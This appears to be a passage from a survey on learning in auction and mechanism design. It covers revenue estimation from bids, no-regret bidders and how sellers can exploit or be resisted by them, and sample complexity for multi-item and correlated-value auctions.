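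With the method from *Mechanism Redesign*, the seller treats the mixture as the old auction and B as the new one, and uses the bids from every round. In an ideal test, bidders would submit separate equilibrium bids for B, so only a share ε of the bids would be informative and the error would grow as √(1/ε). With this method, the error grows only as log(1/ε), although the bound increases faster with the number of bidders.

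The paper's simulations are much more encouraging than its bounds. In one, eight bidders took part in all-pay auctions that normally sold seven items but sold only one with probability 0.001, and the seller wanted to estimate the revenue from the one-item auction. With 1,000 bids, the average error was about 0.0034 per bidder, or roughly 4% of the true revenue. In another simulation, the estimate of B's revenue became more accurate when B ran less often, because bids in A were more informative about that revenue than bids in B.

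A search engine could use such a test to decide how many advertisements to show above its results. The best number varies by keyword, so testing A on some keywords and B on others would reveal only which design is better on average.

This method also leaves out budgets, which matter because an advertiser who spends more under one design has less left for the other. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) finds that simple A/B tests in second-price advertising markets are biased because bidders behave differently during the test than they would if everyone faced the same design. *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing for First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2023) proposes dividing each advertiser's budget between the two designs, so that each design has its own equilibrium.

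### Revenue now or information later

A seller can infer a bidder's value only if a higher bid would improve the bidder's chance of winning. Hartline, Johnsen and colleagues (2019), in *Inference from Auction Prices*, treat this as a basic requirement. The two main tools of revenue maximization, reserve prices and ironing, violate it.

As in truthful auctions, a reserve hides the bidders whose values are below it. Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov (2014) explain in *Mechanism Design for Data Science* that if demand falls over time and the best reserve falls with it, the seller's records will not show this. Bidders whose values are in an ironed range all have the same chance of winning, so they may as well submit the same bid. In the earlier software market with students and firms, a seller who pooled the values between the two groups would not see where in that range new customers' values fell.

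The seller therefore has to give up some revenue today to improve its auction later. Chawla and colleagues replace both tools with versions based on ranks. The seller limits the number of winners instead of setting a reserve, and it pools ranks instead of values, giving the bidders in certain ranks, say second to fourth, the same chance of winning. Bidders don't know in advance how they will rank, so a higher bid still helps unless all ranks are pooled. Pooling ranks does make the bids less informative, because bidders who expect to finish in the pooled ranks gain little by bidding more, so their bids bunch together.

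To choose the best rank-based auction, the seller only needs to know what it would earn by selling to the top bidder, the top two, and so on. For regular distributions, this auction earns at least half of what the optimal auction earns. With n bidders and k items, it also earns at least 1 − k/n of the optimum, which is a better guarantee when items are scarce.

To keep its data informative, the seller can mix in a test auction with a small probability ε. In one such auction, the top bidder always wins, the bottom bidder never does, and each of the others wins with probability 1/2. With this test, the seller can estimate the revenue of every rank-based auction at the 1/√N rate, without the extra factor of log N. The test costs at most a share ε of revenue, but the seller needs enough items to serve about half of the bidders when it runs.

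How much bids reveal also depends on who pays. In an example from the 2014 paper, 100 bidders compete for one item. In a first-price auction, a bidder with a value near the median pays only if it wins, so it typically bids a little below its value. In an all-pay auction, it multiplies that bid by its chance of winning, which is 2^(−99). In theory the seller could still infer the value from the bid, but no real bidder would choose such a tiny bid precisely enough.

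### Bidders from different distributions

If bidders' values come from different distributions, a first-price auction can give the item to the wrong bidder, and its equilibrium is hard to compute. Hartline and Taggart (2016), in *Sample Complexity for Non-truthful Mechanisms*, avoid both problems by having each bidder compete against its own distribution. Their surrogate-ranking mechanism gives each bidder i a list of T numbers, called surrogate values, in descending order. It then works as follows:

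1. For each bidder, the seller draws T − 1 other bids from that bidder's own bid distribution and finds the rank of the bidder's actual bid among them.
2. It replaces the bid with the surrogate value for that rank.
3. It selects the winners with the highest total surrogate value, out of all the sets of bidders it is able to serve.
4. Winners pay their actual bids. In the all-pay version, everyone does.

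For revenue, the best surrogate value for a rank is the average virtual value of a bidder with that rank. Take Ann, whose value is uniform on [0,1], and Bob, whose value is uniform on [0,2], and let T be 4:

| Rank | Ann's surrogate value | Bob's surrogate value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

If Ann ranks first among bids like hers and Bob ranks second among bids like his, Ann wins, even if Bob's bid is higher. If each ranks third or fourth, the seller keeps the item. The mechanism earns about 0.51 on average, or 79% of the optimal 0.646. With T = 20 it earns about 0.61, or 95%.

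The comparison bids come from the same distribution as the bidder's own, so each rank is equally likely. Bob therefore ranks first a quarter of the time whatever his distribution is, so Ann can calculate her chance of winning at each rank from the table alone. She wins 3/4 of the time if she ranks first, 1/2 if she ranks second, and never otherwise. Her problem is the same as in a rank-based auction against three copies of herself. Such an auction has exactly one equilibrium, in which higher values lead to higher bids. The seller can then use the methods of Chawla and colleagues to estimate the surrogate values from past bids.

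For n bidders with regular distributions on [0,1], Hartline and Taggart proved that a number of past bids polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ is enough to come within ε of the optimal truthful mechanism's revenue with probability 1 − δ. The past bids can come from any mechanism in the same family, so the seller can redesign the auction repeatedly. However, the polynomial in their proof is n^28 · ε^(−20) · δ^(−2), ignoring logarithmic factors. For two bidders and ε = 0.1, this is more than 10^28 before including δ. They call their polynomials "clearly impractical" and leave better ones to future work. The mechanism also needs fresh comparison bids each time it runs, which is realistic mainly where many similar auctions take place at once, as in advertising.

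### When bidders are out of equilibrium

All these methods assume that the observed bids are in equilibrium. Fu and Lin (2020), in *Learning Utilities and Equilibria in Non-Truthful Auctions*, object that the bids may not be. They add that bidders must also be short-lived or short-sighted, since otherwise they would consider how their bids affect the next auction.

The data may not reveal the problem. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], but each wrongly believes there is a third. Each then bids two thirds of its value instead of half. The seller, who knows there are two bidders, doubles the bids, concludes that values go up to 4/3, and sets a reserve of 2/3 instead of 1/2. The bids are uniform on [0,2/3], as they would be if values were uniform on [0,4/3] and the bidders were in equilibrium, so no amount of data from this auction would expose the mistake.

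Recurring bidders may instead lead the seller to underestimate their values, if they shade their bids more than the formula assumes in order to keep a later reserve price low. Other researchers have tried to infer values by assuming only that bidders learn from experience, not that they are in equilibrium.

### Starting from values instead

Fu and Lin instead assume that the seller has samples of bidders' values, for example from market research or surveys. The seller then doesn't need to interpret past bids, but must still predict how bidders with these values would bid in a first-price auction.

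To learn from such auctions, the designer has to estimate each bidder's expected gain under every combination of strategies the bidders might use. No finite sample is enough if the strategies can be arbitrary. Suppose Ann bids 1/2 and Bob's value is uniform on [0,1]. Bob might bid 0 if his value is in the sample and 1 otherwise. Ann then wins at every value in the sample, although her true probability of winning is 0.

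The problem is manageable if bids never fall as values rise. Fu and Lin show that a bidder in a first-price or all-pay auction loses nothing by using only strategies of this kind. Leaving ties aside, Ann then beats Bob whenever his value is below some cut-off, and at most m + 1 cut-offs can be told apart using m samples. The number of possible outcome patterns therefore grows only as a power of m, as with the t-level auctions. With n bidders, the pseudo-dimension is at most of the order of n log n, and about n/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate all expected gains to within ε. For 10 bidders, values of at most 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Fu and Lin also show that no method can succeed with substantially fewer.

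The seller can then look for an equilibrium on the samples. If no bidder can gain more than ε′ on the samples by changing its strategy, none can gain more than ε′ + 2ε under the true distribution.

Predicting behaviour in a given auction is easier than finding the best auction, because bidders change their strategies whenever the rules change. Ho and colleagues search for good rules for auctions in which winners pay their bids, using a neural network to decide who wins. Their algorithm computes how bidders respond to the current rules, then slightly changes the bidders' objectives and uses the resulting shift in strategies to estimate which rule change would raise revenue. In their experiments, the resulting auctions earned nearly as much as truthful ones. The convergence guarantee is weaker than for ERM, because the algorithm may stop at rules that no small change improves, even if very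 different rules would earn more. The guarantee also assumes that each set of rules has a single equilibrium. For auctions with several, Ho and colleagues follow one local equilibrium as the rules change.

A designer can also keep the auction as it is and coordinate the bidders. In *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2025), a mediator recommends a bidding strategy to each bidder. The recommendations may be random and correlated, but no bidder can gain by departing from its own, even after considering what it implies about the other bidders' recommendations. Such a Bayes correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than an ordinary equilibrium, and it could prevent the cycles that may arise when bidders adjust their strategies independently. Advertising platforms that already bid on behalf of their customers could act as mediators.

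With about n/ε² value samples, the mediator can again find recommendations such that no bidder can gain more than a small multiple of ε by deviating from them. Every ordinary equilibrium is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium, so a mediator who can choose any Bayes correlated equilibrium can do at least as well for the seller as any ordinary equilibrium does. But economists usually study coordination among bidders as collusion, which can reduce the seller's revenue, and a mediator who works for the bidders may not choose the equilibrium that is best for the seller.

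## What can be learned from agents who are themselves learning?

Equilibrium is a strong assumption when advertisers' rivals, keywords and click rates change every day. Many advertisers use software that adjusts their bids based on how earlier bids performed. A designer can then make the weaker assumption that each bidder is a no-regret agent, whose average payoff approaches that of its best fixed strategy in hindsight. If everyone's strategy is stable, no regret is equivalent to equilibrium, but the assumption also covers bidders who keep changing their bids.

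### Values consistent with low regret

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, showed how to infer values from this assumption in search advertising, where advertisers bid for clicks. Suppose an advertiser's value per click, v, stays the same during the period studied. For any fixed bid b′, let ΔP(b′) be the change in its average number of clicks if it had always bid b′, and ΔC(b′) the change in its average cost. Switching to b′ would have changed its average gain by v · ΔP(b′) − ΔC(b′). If its regret is at most ε, no fixed bid would have gained it more than ε, so for every b′

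v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε.

The search engine can calculate ΔP and ΔC by rerunning past auctions with b′ in place of the advertiser's actual bids, so only v and ε are unknown.

For example, suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks a day for $50. A higher fixed bid would have brought 140 clicks for $90, so 40v ≤ 40 + ε. A lower fixed bid would have brought 60 clicks for $20, so −40v ≤ −30 + ε. If the advertiser has no regret, its value per click is between $0.75 and $1. If its regret may be as high as $10 a day, the range widens to between $0.50 and $1.25.

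Each alternative bid rules out the pairs (v, ε) on one side of a straight line. The remaining pairs form a convex set, which Nekipelov and colleagues call the rationalizable set. Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the 60 clicks would have cost only $6, zero regret would require v to be both at least $1.10 and at most $1. The smallest regret that fits the data is then $2 a day, which is possible only if v is $1.05.

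Choosing the value with the smallest regret turns the set into a single estimate. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016), this value was unique for 119 of 120 bidders. The weaker assumption also requires little extra data. With N sampled auctions, the error in the estimated set shrinks at least as fast as (log N/N)^(1/3) under mild conditions, compared with N^(−1/3) for a similar method that assumes equilibrium.

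Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They studied nine advertisers in one industry who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, and estimated a separate value for each advertisement. The average bid was about 60% of the estimated value. For about 30% of the advertisements, regret was almost zero at some value. For the rest, the advertiser gained up to 40% less than the best fixed bid would have, with the shortfalls spread roughly evenly over that range. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the bidding software was still learning in these cases. Because they chose the values that made regret smallest, the true shortfalls may have been larger.

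The estimates would be most useful if they predicted how bidders respond to new rules. Hartline (2026) reports in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a later version of the method was better than classical methods at predicting behaviour after changes in supply.

### Exploiting agents that follow past averages

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, describe the behaviour on Bing as largely consistent with no-regret learning, which seems generous given the larger shortfalls. They show that a seller who posts the best one-round price every round will earn nearly the optimal one-round revenue per round on average, but can often earn much more with other strategies. The fixed price works because the buyer eventually learns to accept whenever its value is above the price.

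The buyer is vulnerable because most standard no-regret algorithms, including Hedge, are mean-based, meaning that they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Formally, if an action's total payoff is more than γT below another's, the algorithm chooses it with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

In an example from the paper, the buyer's value in each round is 0.25 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The buyer learns separately for each value. Suppose the seller gives the item away for the first 300 of 600 rounds and charges 1 for the rest. The table shows the total the buyer would have gained by taking the item in every round.

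| Value | Total after round 300 | Change in each later round | When the buyer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | −0.75 | After round 400 |
| 0.5 | 150 | −0.5 | Never, as the total reaches zero only at the end |
| 1 | 300 | 0 | Never |

The seller earns 1 per round from round 301 to round 400, and 1/2 per round on average after that, for a total of 200. The best posted price would have earned 150. With a value of 0.5, the buyer pays twice what the item is worth to it for 300 rounds. It still has no regret, because its total gain is zero, the same as if it had never bought.

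Paying more than an item is worth to the buyer looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary.

The seller can extract almost the buyer's entire expected value, which is 300 in the example, by offering more options, each cheap at first and expensive later. The buyer then takes the item in every round and gains almost nothing overall. The model assumes that the seller knows the distribution of values, but one auction achieves this for every distribution. The seller does need the values to be independent draws from the same distribution in every round. If the buyer valued the item at 1 in the first half and at 0 in the second, the seller in the example would give the item away in the first half and sell nothing in the second.

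Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Prior-Free Dynamic Auctions with Low Regret Buyers*, removed this condition. Their seller fixes a schedule of prices in advance and extracts nearly all of the buyer's value for any sequence of values. They first explain the idea with a buyer whose value is always 1 or 2. The seller offers the item at 1.8 throughout, along with a series of other options, each active only during its own short window. Under each of these options, the item is free for the first tenth of the window, then costs 1 until the last tenth, when it costs 2.

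When the buyer's value is 1, the free rounds draw it to the current window, and it pays its full value for most of that window. The high price at the end cancels its early gain, just as the next window opens with free rounds. When its value is 2, the buyer prefers the permanent offer, which would have gained it 0.2 in every round since the start. Each window is too short for the total gain from its option to exceed that amount.

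The seller needs at most about ln(1/ε)/ε³ options, however many rounds there are, to come within ε per round of the buyer's full value, up to a constant factor. Deng and colleagues also proved that the seller needs at least about 1/ε options. The number matters because a buyer who faces too many may not have time to learn about all of them.

These schemes rely on bids above the buyer's value. In the usual advertising auctions a buyer can't gain by overbidding, so its software can leave such bids out. The seller can still beat the best fixed price by using an auction where the buyer pays its bid and lowering the reserve over time. In the earlier example, a reserve of 0.5 for 200 rounds and 0.25 for the remaining 400 earns 175. With a value of 1, the buyer has gained 0.5 in every round by bidding 0.5. A bid of 0.25 would have gained 0.75 per round, but only after round 200, so its total doesn't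 equal the total from bidding 0.5 until round 600. The buyer therefore keeps bidding 0.5.

A truthful auction couldn't do this. Let xⱼ be how often the buyer gets the item when its value is vⱼ, and uⱼ its average gain. For any higher value vᵢ, truthfulness requires

uᵢ ≥ uⱼ + (vᵢ − vⱼ)xⱼ,

because the buyer could act as though its value were vⱼ. A no-regret buyer who never overbids compares its results only with fixed bids, so the term uⱼ drops out. In the example, the buyer gains 1/2 per round with a value of 1, but would have gained 2/3 by copying its own behaviour with a value of 0.5. Maximizing revenue under the weaker constraint is a linear program, and Braverman and colleagues proved that its solution is the most the seller can earn per round, apart from an error that vanishes as T grows.

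Here the best schedule does depend on the distribution. When values lie between 1/H and 1, there are distributions for which even a seller who knows the distribution can earn at most a share of order log log H/log H of the buyer's expected value. Deng and colleagues achieve a share of the same order without knowing the distribution, and a share of order 1/log H for arbitrary sequences of values.

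*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the extraction of nearly all surplus to several mean-based buyers whose values come from one distribution. But learning bidders can also cost a seller money. In a second-price auction, the bidder with the lower value sets the price, but it earns nothing from any bid below its rival's, so it has little reason to learn to bid its full value. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) measures how far the seller's revenue falls short of that from a second-price auction with truthful bids. Even if the stronger bidder is truthful and the weaker one uses Hedge with a standard learning rate, no auction that stays the same in every round can guarantee a shortfall below order T^(3/4) over T rounds.

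### Agents that resist exploitation

In the example with free rounds, a buyer with a value of 0.5 could have gained 100 by copying what it did with a value of 0.25 and stopping after round 400. Ordinary regret doesn't include this missed gain, because it is measured only against fixed actions. Braverman and colleagues designed an algorithm that also avoids regret about not acting as though the buyer had another value. A buyer without this regret satisfies, on average, the constraints of a truthful auction, so the seller can't earn more than it would with the best posted price, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round.

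This is closely related to swap regret, which measures how much an agent could have gained by replacing each of its actions with another one in all the rounds where it used that action. Hartline explains why an agent with no swap regret resists manipulation in a game without private information. If the rounds are grouped by the agent's action, the action in each group is nearly a best response to the designer's average behaviour in those rounds. The designer could have obtained nearly the same payoff by committing to that average behaviour from the start, so it gains almost nothing by changing its behaviour over time.

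A learning agent with small average regret can still choose a worse action for a long time. If its two actions differ in payoff by only 0.001, an average regret of 0.001 allows it to take the action the designer prefers in every round, even if that action is worse for the agent. Games with private information also require stronger conditions than low swap regret.

Algorithms that control swap regret are slower and more complicated than Hedge. In 2024, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan found that a simple algorithm, online gradient ascent, also caps revenue in first-price auctions if it adjusts how often the buyer makes each bid. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) independently show that other standard algorithms work too.

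The main step is short when the buyer chooses between bidding nothing and bidding the price h. Suppose it bids h when its value is in the top share q of its distribution, and let v(q) be the lowest value at which it buys. The seller earns

hq = q · v(q) + q · (h − v(q)).

The first term is the revenue from a posted price of v(q), so it can't exceed the optimum. The second term is positive only when the buyer pays more than its marginal purchase is worth. If the buyer raises q slightly, its payoff changes at a rate of v(q) − h. Suppose the learning algorithm receives this rate as feedback and treats it as the payoff per unit of q. The second term then equals the algorithm's regret, measured in these payoffs, for not choosing q = 0. An algorithm with low regret keeps the sum of these second terms small, which limits how far the seller's revenue can exceed the optimum.

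The exploited buyer instead counted its whole gain from the free rounds against later overpayments. Cai and colleagues show that ordinary low regret isn't enough even in this setting. In one example, the buyer's regret is negative, but the seller earns more than the optimum by an amount proportional to T.

With the new feedback, Hedge keeps both the buyer's regret and the seller's extra revenue to about √(T log K) over T auctions with K possible bids. For a million auctions and 100 bids, this is about 2,100, compared with 10,000 for the earlier √(TK) bound, ignoring constants. Zhao's result holds for several bidders, even if the seller changes the auction in every round, provided that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

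A buyer needs its own value distribution to calculate the feedback, but may not know it. Cai and colleagues let the buyer estimate the distribution from the values it has seen so far and then lower the estimate, much as Guo and colleagues' seller does. Here the lower estimate protects the buyer by keeping the cap on revenue no higher than the true optimum.

If bidders use such algorithms, the seller can no longer exploit them to make up for not knowing the distribution. It can earn at most what the optimal auction earns, and it has to learn about the distribution to find that auction.

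### When both sides learn about the world

Agents may also need to learn facts that the designer doesn't know. Economists usually assume a common prior, meaning that the designer and the agents know the same probability distribution over the possible states of the world. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) studies what a designer can do without a common prior.

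In the main example, a drug company designs trials to persuade a regulator to approve its drugs. The regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones. If both sides know that a third of drugs are good, the best trial for the company recommends approval for every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator is willing to approve it, and two thirds of all drugs are approved.

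Now suppose that neither side knows the share of good drugs. Drugs arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order, and both sides eventually learn whether each was good. The company wants to do nearly as well as if it had used the best fixed trial throughout, given how the regulator would have responded to that trial. No method can guarantee this unless the regulator's behaviour is restricted.

Ordinary low regret doesn't restrict the agent's behaviour enough. A regulator with inside information about every drug could use it only after certain trials and still do as well as any fixed rule, so an unlucky early choice by the company could change the regulator's behaviour permanently. Camara and colleagues therefore assume low counterfactual internal regret, which requires the agent to make full use of any information that its behaviour reveals, including its behaviour under policies that the designer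 didn't choose.

In each round, their designer forecasts the state from past states. The forecasts are calibrated, so about 30% of the drugs with a forecast of 30% turn out to be good. The designer then treats the forecast as the common prior and chooses a policy that works well even if the agent's response is only approximately optimal. If the forecast is one third, for example, the company might recommend 42.5% of bad drugs instead of 50%, so that about 62% of all drugs pass instead of 67%. If a correct decision is worth 1, the regulator then expects to gain 0.05 per drug by following the recommendations instead of rejecting everything.

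The designer ignores the agent's past responses, so the agent has nothing to gain by distorting them. If the agent knows no more than the designer and its counterfactual internal regret vanishes, the designer's average regret also vanishes. It may do so slowly, because the part of the bound that comes from forecasting errors shrinks only as T^(−1/4). If the agent may know more, the designer has to prepare for the worst case, and some loss can remain however long the designer learns. Both sides must also see the true state after each round, which is more realistic when the state is a drug's quality than when it is a buyer's private value.

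Camara later proposed replacing the common prior with a common dataset. The designer commits to a policy, and a single agent responds after learning from the same data. The designer can't fully predict this response, and penalizes policies that are too complex, in a precise sense, because they make it hard to predict.

Some policies make agents' behaviour harder to predict than others, as bonuses for workers show. Suppose a firm and a worker both have records of 100 comparable projects. A bonus of 1,000 for a result that occurs 1% of the time is worth 10 on average. But there is a 37% chance that the records contain no such result, and a 26% chance that they contain at least two, so the worker might reasonably value the bonus at 0, or at 20 or more. A bonus of 20 for a result that occurs half the time is also worth 10 on average, but an estimate from the records would typically be off by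 only about 1. Camara applies the approach to performance pay, vaccine distribution, drug approval and the sale of products in bundles.

### Fitting a model of behaviour

A designer can also predict how agents will respond without inferring their values or assuming that they have low regret. In game-theoretic machine learning, the designer fits a statistical model to the agents' behaviour and then looks for the mechanism that performs best under that model. *Generalization Analysis for Game-Theoretic Machine Learning* (2014) analyses this approach.

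The model is a Markov chain. After each period, the advertisers receive a signal h, such as their number of clicks, position on the page and payments. The probability that their bids change from b to b′ depends only on b and h. The designer can estimate this probability by counting. If advertisers who bid $2 and received few clicks raised their bids to $2.50 in 30 of 100 cases, the estimated probability is 0.3.

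To evaluate a new reserve price, the designer replays past searches and clicks with simulated bids. The auction produces a signal, the model uses it to generate the next bids, and the process repeats. The designer chooses the reserve with the highest simulated revenue. Its shortfall against the best mechanism is at most

2KC · (behaviour error) + 2 · (mechanism error).

The behaviour error is the distance between the estimated and the true transition probabilities. The mechanism error is the largest gap, across the mechanisms considered, between average revenue in the simulation and the long-run average that the fitted model implies. K is the highest possible revenue per round, and C reflects how strongly errors in the transition probabilities affect long-run behaviour.

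The bound on the behaviour error shrinks faster with more data than the bound on the mechanism error, so the designer needs more data on users than on advertisers. The designer also has to reuse the same simulated bids for similar mechanisms. If it ran a separate random simulation for each of infinitely many reserve prices, some would almost certainly look profitable by luck.

More data can't correct the model if its assumptions are wrong. The model assumes that a new mechanism affects bids only through the signals, and that advertisers react to each signal as they did before. An advertiser that hears about a new reserve price may change its bid before receiving any signal. A mean-based learner doesn't fit the model either, because its choices depend on its payoffs since the first round, not just on the latest period.

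In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, by Snow and Krishnamurthy (2026), the designer tries out mechanisms on the agents instead of modelling how they will react. The designer wants outcomes that are good for the agents as a group, and sees how often each agent takes each action but not the agents' payoffs. Revealed-preference theory uses people's choices to test whether they could be maximizing some utility function. Snow and Krishnamurthy extend a classic test of this kind to check whether the agents' observed behaviour could be socially optimal for some set of utility functions. The answer depends on whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

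If there is no solution, the distance from having one, called the Pareto gap, measures how far the behaviour is from passing the test. The designer makes small random changes to the mechanism, observes the new behaviour, and adjusts the mechanism in the direction that reduces the gap. Under the paper's assumptions, this search converges to the mechanism with the smallest gap. If that gap is above zero, no mechanism in the family passes.

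The search needs no theory of how agents react, but each candidate mechanism must run on real agents long enough to reveal their behaviour. A designer with a fitted model can instead test thousands of reserve prices without changing any auctions. Behaviour can also pass the revealed-preference test without being optimal, because the utility functions that make it look optimal may not be the agents' actual ones.

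## Does learning extend to several items, correlated types and two-sided trade?

In most of the sales described so far, each type was a single number, the agents' values were independent, and the designer dealt only with buyers. With several items, the best mechanism may be too complicated to learn. When bidders' values are correlated, it may depend on tiny differences between distributions. In trade between a buyer and a seller, a designer who misjudges the distribution may lose money.

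### Why several items can require long menus

Suppose a hotel has one sea-view room and one quiet room. A guest who wants a single room is equally likely to be one of three types:

| Guest | Value of sea-view room | Value of quiet room |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-seeker | 10 | 0 |
| Light sleeper | 0 | 10 |
| Easy-going | 6 | 6 |

If the hotel only sets a price for each room, it does best by charging 10 for one and 6 for the other, which earns 7.33 on average. It can earn more by charging 10 for either room and 6 for a ticket to a room chosen by coin toss. The easy-going guest buys the ticket. The other two value the ticket at 5, so they pay 10 for the room they want. The hotel then earns 8.67 on average, which is the most the guests are willing to pay.

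Any truthful mechanism for one buyer amounts to a menu like this, in which each entry gives a price and the probability of receiving each item. A single price is optimal for one item, but with several items the seller may want a separate lottery for each further type of buyer. Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* that the optimal menu can have uncountably many entries even for one buyer with independent values. Nobody has a general description of these menus, so the seller can't start from a small class known to contain a good one, as it could with t-level auctions.

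A seller who considers all menus can badly overfit the samples. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Dughmi, Han and Nisan, 2018) gives an example in which a buyer wants one of many items. The buyer values each item independently at 1 with a small probability δ, at 2 with a much smaller probability, and otherwise at 0. With 1,000 items and δ = 0.01, almost every buyer values something at 1 or more, so a price of 1 for every item earns about 1 per buyer. But the menu that earns the most on the samples probably charges 2 for each item and, for each sampled buyer, offers a lottery at price 1 over exactly the items that buyer valued at 1. A new buyer likes a different set of items and finds all of these lotteries overpriced. The menu earns only about 0.02 per new buyer, from the rare buyers who value an item at 2.

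### Correlated and independent item values

The usual remedy for overfitting is to restrict the seller to simple mechanisms. Dughmi and colleagues proved that this restriction can greatly reduce revenue when a buyer's values for different items are correlated. Suppose there are k items with values between 1 and H, where H is less than 2^(k/400). For some distributions, every mechanism that can be described in at most 2^(k/400) bits earns at most a fraction of order 1/log H of the optimal revenue.

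The result holds for any way of describing mechanisms, so it also limits learning. A learning procedure turns a list of samples into a mechanism, so the list describes the mechanism. A short list can't produce a good mechanism, so the seller needs exponentially many samples to do substantially better than 1/log H. The constant 400 makes the bound weak for small k. The bound is only about 1,000 bits with 4,000 items, but more than 10^30 bits with 40,000.

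A seller who charges the same price for every item needs very little data to earn a fraction of order 1/log H of the buyer's expected highest value. If H is 1,000, the buyer's highest value lies in one of about ten ranges (1 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on). At least one range accounts for a tenth of the expected highest value, and the seller can collect at least half of that by charging the bottom of the range.

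Independence makes the problem much easier. Gonczarowski and Weinberg proved that, for n bidders with independent values between 0 and H for k items, a number of samples polynomial in n, k, H and 1/ε is enough to come within ε of the best revenue. Their seller tallies the sampled values of each item separately and finds the best auction for all possible combinations of those values, so the seller doesn't tailor lotteries to the particular buyers in the sample.

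The proof counts the auctions that this procedure could produce. If the seller rounds values to L levels, S samples of one item can give at most (S + 1)^L different tallies, because each level's count is between 0 and S. The logarithm of the number of possible auctions is then at most nkL · ln(S + 1). This grows so slowly with S that enough samples rule out overfitting, as with the finite classes discussed earlier.

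With several bidders, the learned auction is only nearly truthful. The known method for making it exactly truthful takes a number of samples exponential in the number of items. With one bidder, the seller can avoid needing so many samples. *Targeting Makes Sample Efficiency in Auction Design* (2021) reports that polynomial bounds also exist for some structured forms of correlation.

### Enough data but no fast algorithm

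These polynomial bounds cover only the amount of data needed. To use the method of Gonczarowski and Weinberg, the seller must also compute a nearly optimal auction for a known, finite distribution, and nobody knows how to do that quickly for several items. A fast algorithm for known distributions would make their method fast too.

The difficulty remains even when the length of the menu is restricted. Dughmi and colleagues showed that, for large H, it is NP-hard to find a menu of a given length that is guaranteed to earn more than about 63% of what the best menu of that length earns on the samples. They leave open whether the seller could find a somewhat longer menu that does well.

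A seller can also post one price per item instead of offering lotteries. Teng and Wang (2025) report in *Learning Optimal Posted Prices for a Unit-Demand Buyer* that this earns at least a third of the optimal revenue when the buyer wants only one item and has independent values. They proved that, when values lie between 0 and 1, about k/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient to come within ε of the revenue from the best such prices. The earlier bounds were k²/ε² and k/ε⁴.

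Informative samples are rare, as in the earlier lower bound for several bidders, because only about one buyer in k is interested in any given item. The seller needs about 1/ε² such buyers per item.

Teng and Wang couldn't reuse the argument of Guo and colleagues for the upper bound, because higher values can reduce revenue here. Suppose the buyer values item A at 0.5 and item B at 1 or 0 with equal probability. Prices of 0.5 for A and 1 for B earn 0.75 on average. If the value of A rises to 0.6 one time in ten, the buyer chooses A in those cases even when B is worth 1, and average revenue falls to 0.725. Teng and Wang showed that such losses are small when the two distributions are close, which is enough for the proof.

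If the seller can only test one item at one price with each new buyer, about k²/ε³ queries are enough. For 10 items and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 queries, compared with 1,000 samples. Computing the exact best prices is NP-hard even for a known distribution, but a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed additive error.

### Extracting everything from correlated bidders

When bidders' values are correlated, a seller can use side bets like the one in Myerson's example. In 1985, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that the seller can often extract the full surplus with these bets. The item then always goes to the bidder who values it most, and every bidder's expected gain is zero.

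Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Unknown Correlated Distributions*, give a small example with one bidder and a public signal, which could be another bidder's bid:

| Bidder's value | Probability | Chance of a low signal | Chance of a high signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 25% | 75% |

If the seller ignores the signal, its best price is 1 or 3, and either earns 1 on average. Suppose it instead gives the bidder the item for free after a low signal and charges 4 after a high one. The bidder then expects to pay exactly their value, whether it is 1 or 3, so they are just willing to take part. The seller earns 5/3 on average, which is the bidder's average value.

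To design such a bet, the seller solves one linear equation per type, setting that type's expected payment equal to its value. A solution exists for any values if the types' signal distributions are linearly independent. With several bidders, the seller first runs a second-price auction and then uses the other bids as the signal for each bidder's bet. The seller chooses the bets to take back what each bidder expects to gain from the auction.

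The condition can hold even when the correlation is very weak, but the bets must then be very large. Suppose the chance of a high signal is 1/2 − c for value 1 and 1/2 + c for value 3. The bidder must pay 2 − 1/(2c) after a low signal and 2 + 1/(2c) after a high one. The table uses c = 0.25. If c is 0.01, the bidder receives 48 after a low signal and pays 52 after a high one.

### When the estimate is slightly wrong

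Small errors in the estimated distribution can eliminate the seller's gain from these bets. In the example with c = 0.25, suppose a bidder with value 1 has a 30% chance of a high signal, not the estimated 25%. The bidder then expects to pay 1.2 for an item worth 1, so it does not take part. The seller then sells only to bidders with value 3 and earns 1, the same as with a posted price.

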